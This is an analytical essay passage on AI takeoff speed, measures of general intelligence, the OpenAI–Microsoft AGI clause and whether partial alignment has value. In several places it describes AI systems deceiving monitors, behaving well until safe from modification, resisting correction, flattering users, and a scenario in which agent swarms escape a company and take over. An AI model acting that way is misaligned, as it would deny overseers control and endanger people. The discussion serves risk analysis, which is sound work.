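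Christiano also claimed that slower takeoff means faster progress, because if the date of superintelligence is fixed, AI has large effects earlier in a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky objected that the date isn't fixed. On his graph, the slow line starts rising a little before the fast one peaks, and reaches the top later.

The two sides held different things constant when they compared how soon a gradual or sudden takeoff would arrive. Suppose superintelligence needs 100 units of research and people do 5 a year. If AI doesn't help until the end, this takes 20 years. If AI makes research another 10% faster each year, the total passes 100 in the twelfth year, so the gradual path arrives eight years sooner. This assumes that both paths need the same 100 units. Yudkowsky thought somebody might find a way to build general intelligence with far less research, in which case the sudden path could come first.

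A commenter on *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* argues that even a completely new method would take a while to pass through the human range, because it would first become viable on an enormous number of chips. The commenter expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, somebody will have used a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. This is plausible if computing power can substitute for ideas, but the extra time wouldn't help much if the first big system was already dangerous.

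The arrival date of AGI and the speed of takeoff can also vary separately. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to make the strongest case that an early arrival followed by a slow takeoff is safest, and finds that case stronger than expected. This path might be safest partly because a company that builds AGI while chips are scarce can't immediately run a billion copies.

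Finally, people measure takeoff between different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes several, including the arrival of an AI with some given ability, its first large effect on the physical world, the point of no return, a visible takeover and everyone's death. He adds that recursive self-improvement won't begin at one identifiable minute, but that it is still useful to talk about it having clearly begun. *My AI Opinions*, by Alexander, measures from AGI to an AI that could produce a century of technological progress in a year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories, so its definition of calendar speed doesn't depend on whether anyone gives the AI that control.

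### One number for the feedback

Yudkowsky's "keyhole" argument depended on how strongly improvements in AI feed back into further improvements. For software, one number, *r*, can express this. Each time the total research effort ever put into AI software doubles, software efficiency (the amount of AI work a given set of chips can do) doubles *r* times. Doubling the research therefore makes software four times as efficient if *r* is 2, and about 1.4 times as efficient if *r* is 0.5. Forethought used this parameter in 2025 to study whether AI could set off a software explosion without any more chips.

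Suppose AI now does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling of efficiency requires the total research effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Putting these together, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At *r* = 1 the factor is exactly 1 and growth is exponential. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer. This is the toy equation dy/dt = y^k from the discussion of *Hard Takeoff*, with *r* in the place of *k*.

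In this hypothetical example, the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Length of the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 511 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 2.2 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.7 years |

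If *r* never changes, the threshold at 1 is real, as Yudkowsky's keyhole argument implied, but it makes a sharp difference only in the limit of infinitely many doublings. Over the first ten, any *r* from 0.8 to 1.2 gives a takeoff of between three and twelve years, so the keyhole is much wider than it looks in the equation. It would also be hard to tell which side of the threshold *r* was on, because the second doubling takes 7.1 months at 0.8 and 5.3 months at 1.2, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide.

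The assumption that *r* stays constant is the least realistic part. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so *r* probably falls at some point, and the explosion dies out or levels off. AI also can't speed up every part of research equally. If half of research time is spent waiting for experiments that take as long as ever, even infinitely fast thinking can only double the overall pace. More generally, the tasks that resist improvement limit growth, which economists call a Baumol effect. This can keep growth modest even when machines do nearly everything.

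Ryan Greenblatt's estimates cover a wide range. His median guess is that automating AI research would speed up progress roughly twentyfold for months or years. At his 25th percentile, progress is barely faster than before, because automation only makes up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. A yes-or-no answer to "Will there be an intelligence explosion?" leaves out most of this range. Two people could at least find where they disagree by estimating *r*, how long it stays high and how much of the work AI can speed up.

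### What people should prepare

Alexander concluded from the original pair that those who expect a fast takeoff should get the technical details of alignment right in advance, because there won't be any trial and error. One actor will control the process and, if careful, can do everything properly without lobbying any government. Those who expect a slow takeoff should worry less about having every detail ready, because they'll have warnings and a chance to test weaker systems. They should worry more about being able to steer governments and companies, because nobody will be in charge.

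*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* applies this to an AI that behaves well until it is safe from modification. If the AI could suddenly become far more capable than everything around it, developers must make sure it never lies about its intentions. If each AI is only slightly better than the last, including the ones monitoring it, people could shut down bad systems as they appear. Failures would look more like the release of Windows Vista than like world domination, and research should concentrate on the problems people can't fix as they arise. The weak point is the assumption that every AI stays only slightly better than its monitors for as long as people need to act, which requires enough calendar time as well as continuity.

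A slow takeoff can be harder to handle than a fast one in some ways. A commenter under the 2018 essay pointed out that in a fast takeoff, an aligned AI only has to be capable enough to stop anyone from building a misaligned one. In a slow takeoff, it has to stay safe while competing with misaligned AIs that companies have already deployed. Christiano agreed that neither case is strictly easier. He was wary of having one plan for each simple scenario, because the real world would probably be messier than any of them. Even his slow takeoff took only a few years, and he warned that people could easily mishandle it if they hadn't prepared.

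Treating speed and continuity as separate variables allows for more than two plans. Someone who expects fast, continuous progress needs both early technical work and institutions that can act within weeks. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people would have to make decisions in rapid succession about new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy, resources in space and the moral status of digital beings. People would still have to make these decisions if alignment were solved.

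Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a paper by the research organisation RAND that instead advises the United States to keep its options open, because so much about the next phase of takeoff is unknown. The government would invest in AI safety, develop ways to see what the most advanced systems can do and technology to verify possible agreements, and write emergency plans. These measures cost money in every scenario, but a country that prepares for only one takeoff speed could lose far more if it is wrong.

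By 2026 some people had also begun to treat speed as something to control instead of something to forecast. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth's distinction between a pause, which means stepping on the brakes, and pacing, which means not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless someone can turn it off. Most supporters of pacing want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents want, but not at the extreme speeds that recursive self-improvement might bring. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of the principles in Dario Amodei's proposals for legislation is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

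### Christiano in November 2026

Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of slow takeoff, now expects things to move very fast. In a recent interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at maybe one in three if the current trajectory continues and nobody slows down. He means AI that is much better than people at almost everything, that people would have very little chance of controlling, and that would be powerful enough to overthrow the government. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed. In Patel's earlier *Paul Christiano* episode, he gave timelines of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

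Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the scenario Christiano has in mind. In it, a swarm of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of the company and escapes. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government.

Christiano could believe all of this and still expect continuous progress. His short-term worry is that companies are automating more and more of AI development, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of the labour going into it. He made the same argument against Yudkowsky years ago, when he said that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. When he says there is little chance of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth", he is explaining how many things would go wrong in so short a time, and continuous progress can still be very disruptive.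 Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks that apart from the timing, the picture is remarkably close to what Christiano might have described in 2016.

Christiano's economic test for slow takeoff is less likely to be met. Suppose superintelligence arrives in November 2027 and world output doubles in the following year. For takeoff to count as slow, output would have to double between November 2023 and November 2027. If it grew about 3% a year for the first three years, it would need to grow by 83% in the fourth. So this would almost certainly be a fast takeoff by the 2018 definition, unless superintelligence took several more years to affect output. Christiano always allowed for a fast takeoff, and around the time of the 2021 debate he still gave it about a one in three chance. The economic warning he expected may never come, even if the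 mechanism he described is working.

The call for a pause follows from speed combined with poor security. Christiano wants the companies to stop algorithmic progress until they can protect their models' weights and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal the models in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and a company that saw its AI becoming dangerous could no longer slow down without letting China take the lead. He also argues for pausing now instead of later. With *r* at 1.5 in the table above, the first doubling takes six months and the tenth about three weeks. A three-month pause gives up half a doubling at the beginning but at least four by the tenth, and few companies would volunteer for that if a rival had a copy of their model.

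He isn't relying on alignment being solved in time, either. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the remaining hope is that AI finds the solution during the intelligence explosion. According to Mowshowitz, he estimates a 50% chance of disaster overall if companies move as fast as they can. If the dangerous period is only six to twelve months away, an institution that takes six months to respond can do so only once or twice before then. A pause would give it more chances to respond, and nobody would have to settle whether AI progress includes a sudden jump.

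There are reasons to doubt that things will go this fast. Patel asked Christiano why AI revenue was growing more slowly when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found that AI progress had doubled. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responds to a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees no sign of an approaching explosion. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but partly agrees, having long argued that current models are less productive because they learn poorly on the job. Slow revenue growth is decent evidence that AI isn't yet transforming the economy. It's much weaker evidence about AI research, where AI companies use their own products and don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt them.

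Ege Erdil is more sceptical than Christiano. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, whereas Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. The two agreed that their probabilities aren't hugely different and that the world needs a workable plan at either probability.

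## Narrow versus general AI: from a dividing line to a profile of abilities

Ege Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be good at both video games and laundry. Such an AI would hardly be narrow, but it would fall well short of what most people mean by AGI. It doesn't clearly fit either category, though the distinction between narrow and general AI worked well enough for about twenty years.

### What the pair was for

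Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg coined and popularised the term AGI in 2002, as Jasmine Sun recounts in *agi (disambiguation)*. Goertzel wanted a book title and a way to distinguish a new research community from work on narrow AI. At the time, Toner notes, each AI model did one thing, such as recognising zip codes, detecting credit card fraud or filtering spam. Nobody needed to say exactly where generality began, because every system anyone could build fell far short of it.

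The distinction between narrow and general AI focused risk arguments on systems that could act across domains. A chess program can't take over a country, however well it plays, because it can only choose chess moves. A takeover needs some mix of hacking, persuasion, planning and engineering, and people expected a single general system to combine them. On this view, the danger begins with that system, and the narrow systems before it are harmless and not very informative. The resulting strategy was to work out in advance how to align one powerful agent.

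### Many services and no single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a different picture, which he called comprehensive AI services. In this picture, developers automate more and more of the tasks in AI research, so AI improves at an increasing rate. The improvement happens across a network of tools and people, without any single system having to rewrite itself. The network produces services, each built for a task, including the task of developing new services. Once it can supply a service for almost any task, the network as a whole is generally intelligent, even if nothing in it is a general agent with its own long-term goals.

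Drexler gives the example of a translation system, which might do better if it knew a great deal of psychology, history and chemistry, but whose job still ends when it has produced the text. Broad knowledge doesn't by itself give a system goals that extend beyond its task. The word "general" had covered broad knowledge, such goals, and the ability to learn anything new, and Drexler's main contribution was to separate them.

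Drexler concluded that developers can test a stable product thoroughly before release, which is harder with a system that keeps changing itself. He saw little incentive to build self-transforming agents, since services could do everything useful that such agents could. Advanced services would also come first, so people could use some of them, such as security services, to contain any dangerous agent built later. But he didn't think a world of AI services would be safe, since they could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build.

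Today's systems partly match each picture. As Drexler expected, companies train a model centrally and then release a version whose weights stay fixed while customers use it. AI speeds up AI research by doing more of the work, without any model rewriting itself. Companies also run many agents side by side. For example, OpenAI (2026) describes its product Frontier as a way to build, deploy and manage teams of agents.

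But the services mostly come from the same few general models. Drexler saw little reason for a translation system to be able to develop AI, yet one model can now both translate a contract and write code for training its successor. He also seems to have underestimated the demand for agents. Somebody who wants more money has an obvious use for an agent that can earn it with little supervision, and a set of bounded services is a poor substitute because somebody has to coordinate them. Four years after his report, Drexler still thought its abstract model fitted reality quite well, though he admitted that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated.

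So current AI has much of the breadth of the feared general system and much of the organisation of Drexler's services. That organisation is more reassuring when tasks are short and bounded, like translating a page. Running a business for a month leaves room for plans that nobody asked for, and many tasks fall in between. One service can also check another, but the check is worth much less if both are copies of the same model, because they may share the same faults.

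### Levels of AGI

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single line between narrow and general AI with levels, inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars. They rated systems on generality and on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definition of generality: "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold".

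| Level | Name | Performance on most tasks in its range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | About that of an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level above 0 has a narrow and a general version. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, the Go program AlphaGo counted as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", while the general models of about 2024 were only "Emerging AGI". The levels can therefore describe one system as superb at one thing and another as mediocre at many, which the labels "narrow" and "general" alone couldn't do.

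However, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that the scheme still treats generality as either "narrow" or "general". They proposed five levels of generality instead, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are.

The phrase "most tasks" can also reintroduce a sharp threshold. Suppose it means more than half, and a model performs at expert level on 49% of tasks but no better than an unskilled person on the rest. Under the table's definitions, it is Emerging AGI. If it reaches expert level on another 2% of tasks, its rating jumps to Expert AGI, skipping Competent, although it is still poor at 49% of tasks.

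### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) grades generality directly. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten components worth 10 points each. The components come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on human ability tests. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the well-known sceptic Gary Marcus.

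| Component | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising words to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and using information for a short time | 2 | 4 |
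| Long-term memory storage | Learning from recent experience and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

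Each component is divided into parts. General knowledge, for instance, gives 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. Some questions are as easy as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. There is no fixed set of questions, so anyone can assess a new model by hand with the best tests available.

Both models are old by now, but the change in score is still instructive. The total rose by 30 points in about two years, but three of the ten components didn't improve at all, and one of those stayed at zero. Someone who projected from this pace that the total would reach 100 in about three more years would be assuming that learning from experience would soon start to improve as fast as mathematics had, and nothing in these two columns supports that.

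Critics soon objected to the averaging. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that an average can hide the complete absence of ability in one domain behind exceptional strength in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines an AI that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage. Its speed adds 9 points to its AGI score, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent.

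One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten percentages together and takes the tenth root, so one very low score pulls the result down sharply. GPT-5 would score 0% because its memory storage score is 0%. If that score alone rose to 10%, its geometric mean would jump to 49%, while its ordinary average would go from 57% to 58%. The geometric mean makes sense for someone who thinks each ability is indispensable, and the average for someone who thinks they can substitute for one another. For most practical purposes, it seems better to look at the ten scores and skip the total.

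### Two models that score 60

Two imaginary models have the same total score. Model A has full marks in knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory and memory retrieval, and zero in the other four components. Model B scores 6 out of 10 in all ten components.

Model A gives much better advice, so its developer should worry about who is asking and what they do with the answers. But it doesn't learn between sessions, so the results of a safety test before release will still be fairly accurate six months later, unless somebody connects it to an external store of notes. Reynolds says many current systems use such stores to imitate a lasting memory.

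Model B gives worse advice, but it remembers part of what it experiences, so it might learn which misbehaviour its monitors catch. A test before release could be out of date within weeks, so the developer would have to keep testing the model and might want to limit what it can store. A rule that applied the same precautions to every model scoring 60 would be badly suited to at least one of these two.

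Even the full profile omits some dangerous abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately measure abilities common among well-educated people and leave out specialised know-how. Two models with identical scores in all ten components could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into computers or design a pathogen. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the Google DeepMind levels, argues that existing efforts still don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare AI with people robustly enough. Fixing these problems would improve the measure of generality, but assessing whether a model can design a pathogen would still require a separate test.

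### Whether AGI is a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that AGI isn't a milestone at all. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose detonation was unmistakable and had immediate effects on the war. In their view, AGI would be neither obvious when it arrived nor immediate in its effects. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, some prominent commentators called it a kind of AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if a company announced AGI tomorrow, businesses and governments would have no reason to do anything differently.

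One reason they give is that economic effects depend on adoption, which took decades for electricity and computers. Another is that people confuse capability with power. An AI system can prove a theorem with capability alone, which is a property of the system, but to order materials and direct experiments it also needs power, which depends on what people allow it to do. So people could keep control of very capable systems by limiting their power, and there would be no level of capability at which human control ends.

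This is good advice for as long as the limits hold. But a capable AI can gain power that nobody gave it. For example, one that is good enough at hacking can get into computers its developers never connected it to. The argument about adoption is also weaker inside AI companies, which can use a new model for research as soon as they finish it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement might be possible and want early warning of it. They point out that definitions of AGI don't provide that warning, because an AI could qualify as AGI and be far from improving itself, or the reverse.

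In 2026 Toner reached a similar conclusion about the word for a different reason. She argues that AI has progressed unevenly, so it doesn't meet all the definitions of AGI at about the same time, as it would have if it had advanced evenly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human. Toner cites serious people who announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was at least a decade away. She compares the concept to a cloud, which works as a landmark from a distance but is useless for directions once you are inside it.

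She suggests that people who expect a sudden change should name the particular milestone they think will cause it:

| Milestone | What it could lead to, according to Toner |
|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | An intelligence explosion |
| AI as adaptable as humans | Massive, irrecoverable job loss |
| AI that no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else | AI that could dispense with people |
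| AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status | A radical change in how people should treat AI |

Toner's milestones are more useful than asking about AGI because each calls for different preparation. Unemployment insurance, for example, would not address the risks of an AI that can run its own chip factories. But the milestones are still yes-or-no, so Toner replaces one vague threshold with several more specific ones. Full automation of research is plausibly a real threshold, since the last few tasks left to people can hold back all the rest. "As adaptable as humans" needs a definition almost as much as AGI does. Companies can also make a specific milestone vague. Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but The Decoder reports that they plan to "define what that means" when they get there.

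### What generality still changes

Generality would still matter if people stopped using the word AGI. Skills learned in one domain can transfer to others, so a company that trains a model for one purpose may also get abilities it didn't plan for. Toner herself thinks ChatGPT in 2022 was below human level in most ways but "general" in a sense earlier AI wasn't. A regulator can approve a spam filter by checking how it filters spam, but nobody can list every use of a general model and check each one. This is one reason some laws treat general-purpose AI separately.

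Transfer might even produce a threshold. Suppose that each skill a model learns makes it able to learn *k* others, on average. If *k* is below 1, one new skill leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + ... = 1/(1 − *k*) skills in total, which is 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if it is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the chain continues until there are no skills left to learn. A small rise in *k* could therefore turn separate skills into general ability, much as adding one more brick sets off the chain reaction in Yudkowsky's uranium pile.

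There is little evidence for a chain that strong. Seven of the ten components improved together between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Transfer could explain this, but so could a company working on all seven at once. The other three did not change, which suggests that transfer has limits, or at least had them in 2025.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) bases a forecast on those limits. He predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering large clusters of AI chips within a few years. He thinks it is reasonable to expect AI to automate at least some research on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model), such as choosing architectures and data, in two to three years. This work has clear measures of success, like training speed or cost per answer, so AI can improve by trial and error. But he thinks this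 work will not make models "dramatically different in nature", and that economically valuable superhuman abilities may not appear outside mathematics and coding.

Paul Christiano, who thinks superintelligence could come very soon, also starts from the automation of AI development, but he and Lambert differ over whether faster engineering leads to general ability. Lambert says good ideas will matter more as coding gets easier, and he doesn't expect AI's research skill to improve in dramatic steps. An optimist about AI research could answer that running a hundred times as many experiments will turn up some of those ideas anyway. Lambert also describes models as already superhuman at searching the scientific literature and connecting fields whose specialists rarely talk to one another. That ability is neither mathematics nor coding, and it comes from breadth. His example therefore makes the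 boundary between narrow and general ability look less secure than his forecast requires.

### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years a great deal of money depended on whether AGI existed. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Its charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to any system that met this definition. In November 2023 VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board, including Toner, would decide when the company had achieved AGI.

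The charter's definition was too loose for a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that the companies had privately agreed on a different definition the year before. OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition set a numerical threshold, but it had little to do with generality, since a company can make that much from a narrow business, as Saudi Aramco did in 2024 when it made more than $100 billion by selling oil.

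In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to confidential research methods still depended on the panel, though the research access would end in 2030 at the latest. By then both chief executives had publicly played down the term "AGI". The Decoder pointed out that Altman had called it "not a super useful term" that August.

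OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue. If revenue were $50 billion a year, a verdict one year earlier would save OpenAI about $10 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount. With that much at stake, the panel would have had to settle a question on which serious researchers differed by a decade or more.

In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, they changed the deal. According to OpenAI (2026), revenue payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft published the same terms. Neither company's list mentions AGI, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Quartz (2026)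 reported that Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI before working out what it owes.

The companies also had commercial reasons for this. Quartz cites reports that Microsoft had considered suing over a $50 billion cloud deal between OpenAI and Amazon because it thought the deal might breach its exclusive rights. So the new agreement is only modest evidence that AGI was unworkable as a legal test. Still, the companies chose to tie payments to a date, which is just as binary as AGI but which nobody can dispute, when they could have used a graded score of AI ability.

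A date can't serve the clause's original purpose. OpenAI had asked Microsoft to leave AGI to "the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity" because it thought such a powerful technology shouldn't belong to an investor. The companies had largely abandoned that idea by October 2025, when they extended the licence to models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". If OpenAI builds something far more capable than people in 2028, Microsoft will have a licence to it for four more years, on the same terms as for a slightly better chatbot.

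## Aligned versus misaligned: whether partial alignment has partial value

A licence to a system far more capable than people is worth little if the system won't do what its owners intend. People usually discuss that danger by asking whether a system is aligned or misaligned, but they use these terms to describe three different scales. "Aligned" can refer to how closely a system's values match those of the people it serves, or to how reliably it acts on those values. When people say that alignment is hard, they are referring to how much work it takes to achieve both.

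### What the one word combines

Two AI bookkeepers could both count as misaligned because they do things their employer wouldn't want. The first has exactly the same goals as its employer, but on long jobs it loses track and pays some invoices twice. The second never loses track, but it puts slightly more weight on making the quarterly figures look good than on making them true. A better memory would fix the first bookkeeper, but it would make the second better at hiding losses.

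Calling an AI's values close also requires saying what they are close to. A user may want an AI to do what they said, what they meant or what is best for them, and each of these can conflict with what other people want. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* gives the example of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. Positive feedback from users had produced a model that flattered people too much, though many users still rated it highly. The model was close to one target, its users' ratings, but some way from another, their interests. The post compares alignment to a marriage, which needs maintenance because both partners keep changing. A commenter replied that a system able to do all the maintenance would count as a solution. That seems fair, but the system would have to keep working long after any test its developers ran before release.

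*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* expands an idea from Chris Olah of Anthropic into a scale. It ranks possible worlds by what it would take to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. Difficulty here is a property of the alignment problem, not of any one system.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training and sensible instructions |
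| 2 | Careful training on people's ratings of the AI's behaviour |
| 3 | The same, with AI-generated ratings to cover unusual cases |
| 4 | Methods that let people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided |
| 5 | Level 4, with AI researchers helping to improve the methods |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects the AI's internal workings for deception |
| 7 | Experiments on contained but potentially catastrophic systems |
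| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI generalises from training |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because the problem has no solution |

The ten levels are ranked by difficulty, but nobody can say how much harder level 8 is than level 4. The post suggests big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. From level 6 on, an AI can learn to deceive people even if they judge its behaviour perfectly. From level 8 on, it becomes so capable so suddenly that nobody can safely experiment on it. So even a ten-point scale may contain a couple of thresholds.

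If the true level is low, misuse and structural risks deserve a larger share of the effort. In the middle of the scale, researchers need better technical methods and governments need to give them time. Near the top, the best use of testing may be to demonstrate the danger and build support for stopping. The wrong plan could do damage. Training on people's ratings, for example, is enough at level 2, but at level 8 it makes a dangerous system look safe and sell better. Because nobody knows the level, Olah advises backing any method that goes beyond what people would work on anyway and would reduce the risk at some of these levels.

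The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, distinguishes solving the problem from handling or avoiding it. People have solved it if they build superintelligent agents, can safely get the main benefits from them and haven't lost control. They have "handled" it if they keep control but can use such agents only in limited ways, perhaps for mathematics in a locked-down laboratory. They have "avoided" it if they never build such agents. Giving up the benefits to stay safe is a "costly non-failure". The problem could be handled even if a superintelligence shared nobody's values, which is hard to express with only the words "aligned" and "misaligned".

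### Whether 95% alignment gives 95% of the value

In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI says that it doesn't, because designers who knew what they were doing could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error. But it says "partial alignment" would probably still be catastrophic. An AI could act nicely 95% of the time today for many reasons that wouldn't lead to a good future, and too much would change between the AIs that people can safely study and the first ones past the point of no return.

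A lot depends on what the 95% measures.

| What is 95% right | What people get |
|---|---|
| The AI uses 95% of its resources as people would want, and the rest harmlessly | About 95% of the value |
| There is a 95% chance that the AI is fully aligned | 95% of the value on average, with a 5% chance of disaster |
| The AI behaves well on 95% of the occasions when it could seize power | A 49% chance of surviving 14 such occasions, and a 0.6% chance of surviving 100 |
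| The AI cares about 19 of the 20 things that people value | 95% of the value if the things add up, and none if they multiply |

The third row assumes that the occasions are independent. The last row involves the same choice as averaging AGI scores, where a single zero either lowers the overall score by a few points or reduces it to zero. People who expect a small omission to ruin the future call this idea the fragility of value.

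Carlsmith sets out the assumptions behind the argument that, because value is fragile, a superintelligence must have perfect values. The argument assumes that nobody can limit what a superintelligence is able to do, that motives such as "don't lie" won't restrain it, and that it won't let people correct it or shut it down. It would then pursue its long-term goals to an extreme, and the result would be nearly worthless unless those goals were exactly right. Carlsmith doesn't take any of these steps for granted. He thinks that limits on an AI's options probably have a role, that rule-like motives could help, and that people shouldn't give up on being able to correct it.

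Whether people can correct the AI makes the biggest difference. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance each year of developing a fault that would end in disaster if nobody fixed it. Without any fixes, the chance of avoiding disaster for 20 years is 36%. If people catch and fix nine out of ten such faults in time, the chance rises to 90%. It rises because the AI lets people fix its faults, even though its values are no closer to theirs.

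It therefore matters which 5% is missing. An AI that accepts correction but has slightly odd tastes in architecture is much safer than one that has excellent taste but doesn't accept correction. Carlsmith's own standard requires some superintelligent AIs to be willing to help keep their successors safe. He and MIRI agree that perfection is unnecessary, but they disagree about whether people can build an AI that still accepts correction once it is powerful enough to refuse.

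Some also argue that AIs needn't share human values at all, as long as they can get what they want by working, trading and obeying the law. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, could earn money and buy them. On this view, AIs need to be much less aligned, but only while revolting is riskier for them than working. If one AI or a group of them became able to take over easily, closer alignment would be necessary again.

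### When nearly right is worse than wrong

Both sides of that dispute assume that more alignment is never harmful. Brian Tomasik questions this in an essay on near misses on his website, Reducing Suffering. An AI that has learned to care about minds might create a vast number of them, so a small mistake about what makes them happy could cause vast suffering, whereas an AI that only wants to make paperclips has no particular interest in creating minds. In one of Tomasik's scenarios, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, and it fills it with creatures with severe depression or anxiety. In another, which he calls a toy example, a stray error reverses the sign of a perfect description of human values, and the AI sets out to produce the worst possible world.

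In a similar case in 2016, an aide asked the IT staff of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign about a suspicious email to its chairman, John Podesta. The staff member who emailed back meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and told the aide that Podesta should change his password. The typo did harm that a reply of pure gibberish would not have done.

Tomasik draws the risk of a near miss as a curve that rises and then falls as alignment research improves. Without any such research, nobody tries to give AI human values, so it can't narrowly miss them, and with perfect research it gets them right. Whether a bit more research makes a near miss more likely therefore depends on which side of the peak current research is on.

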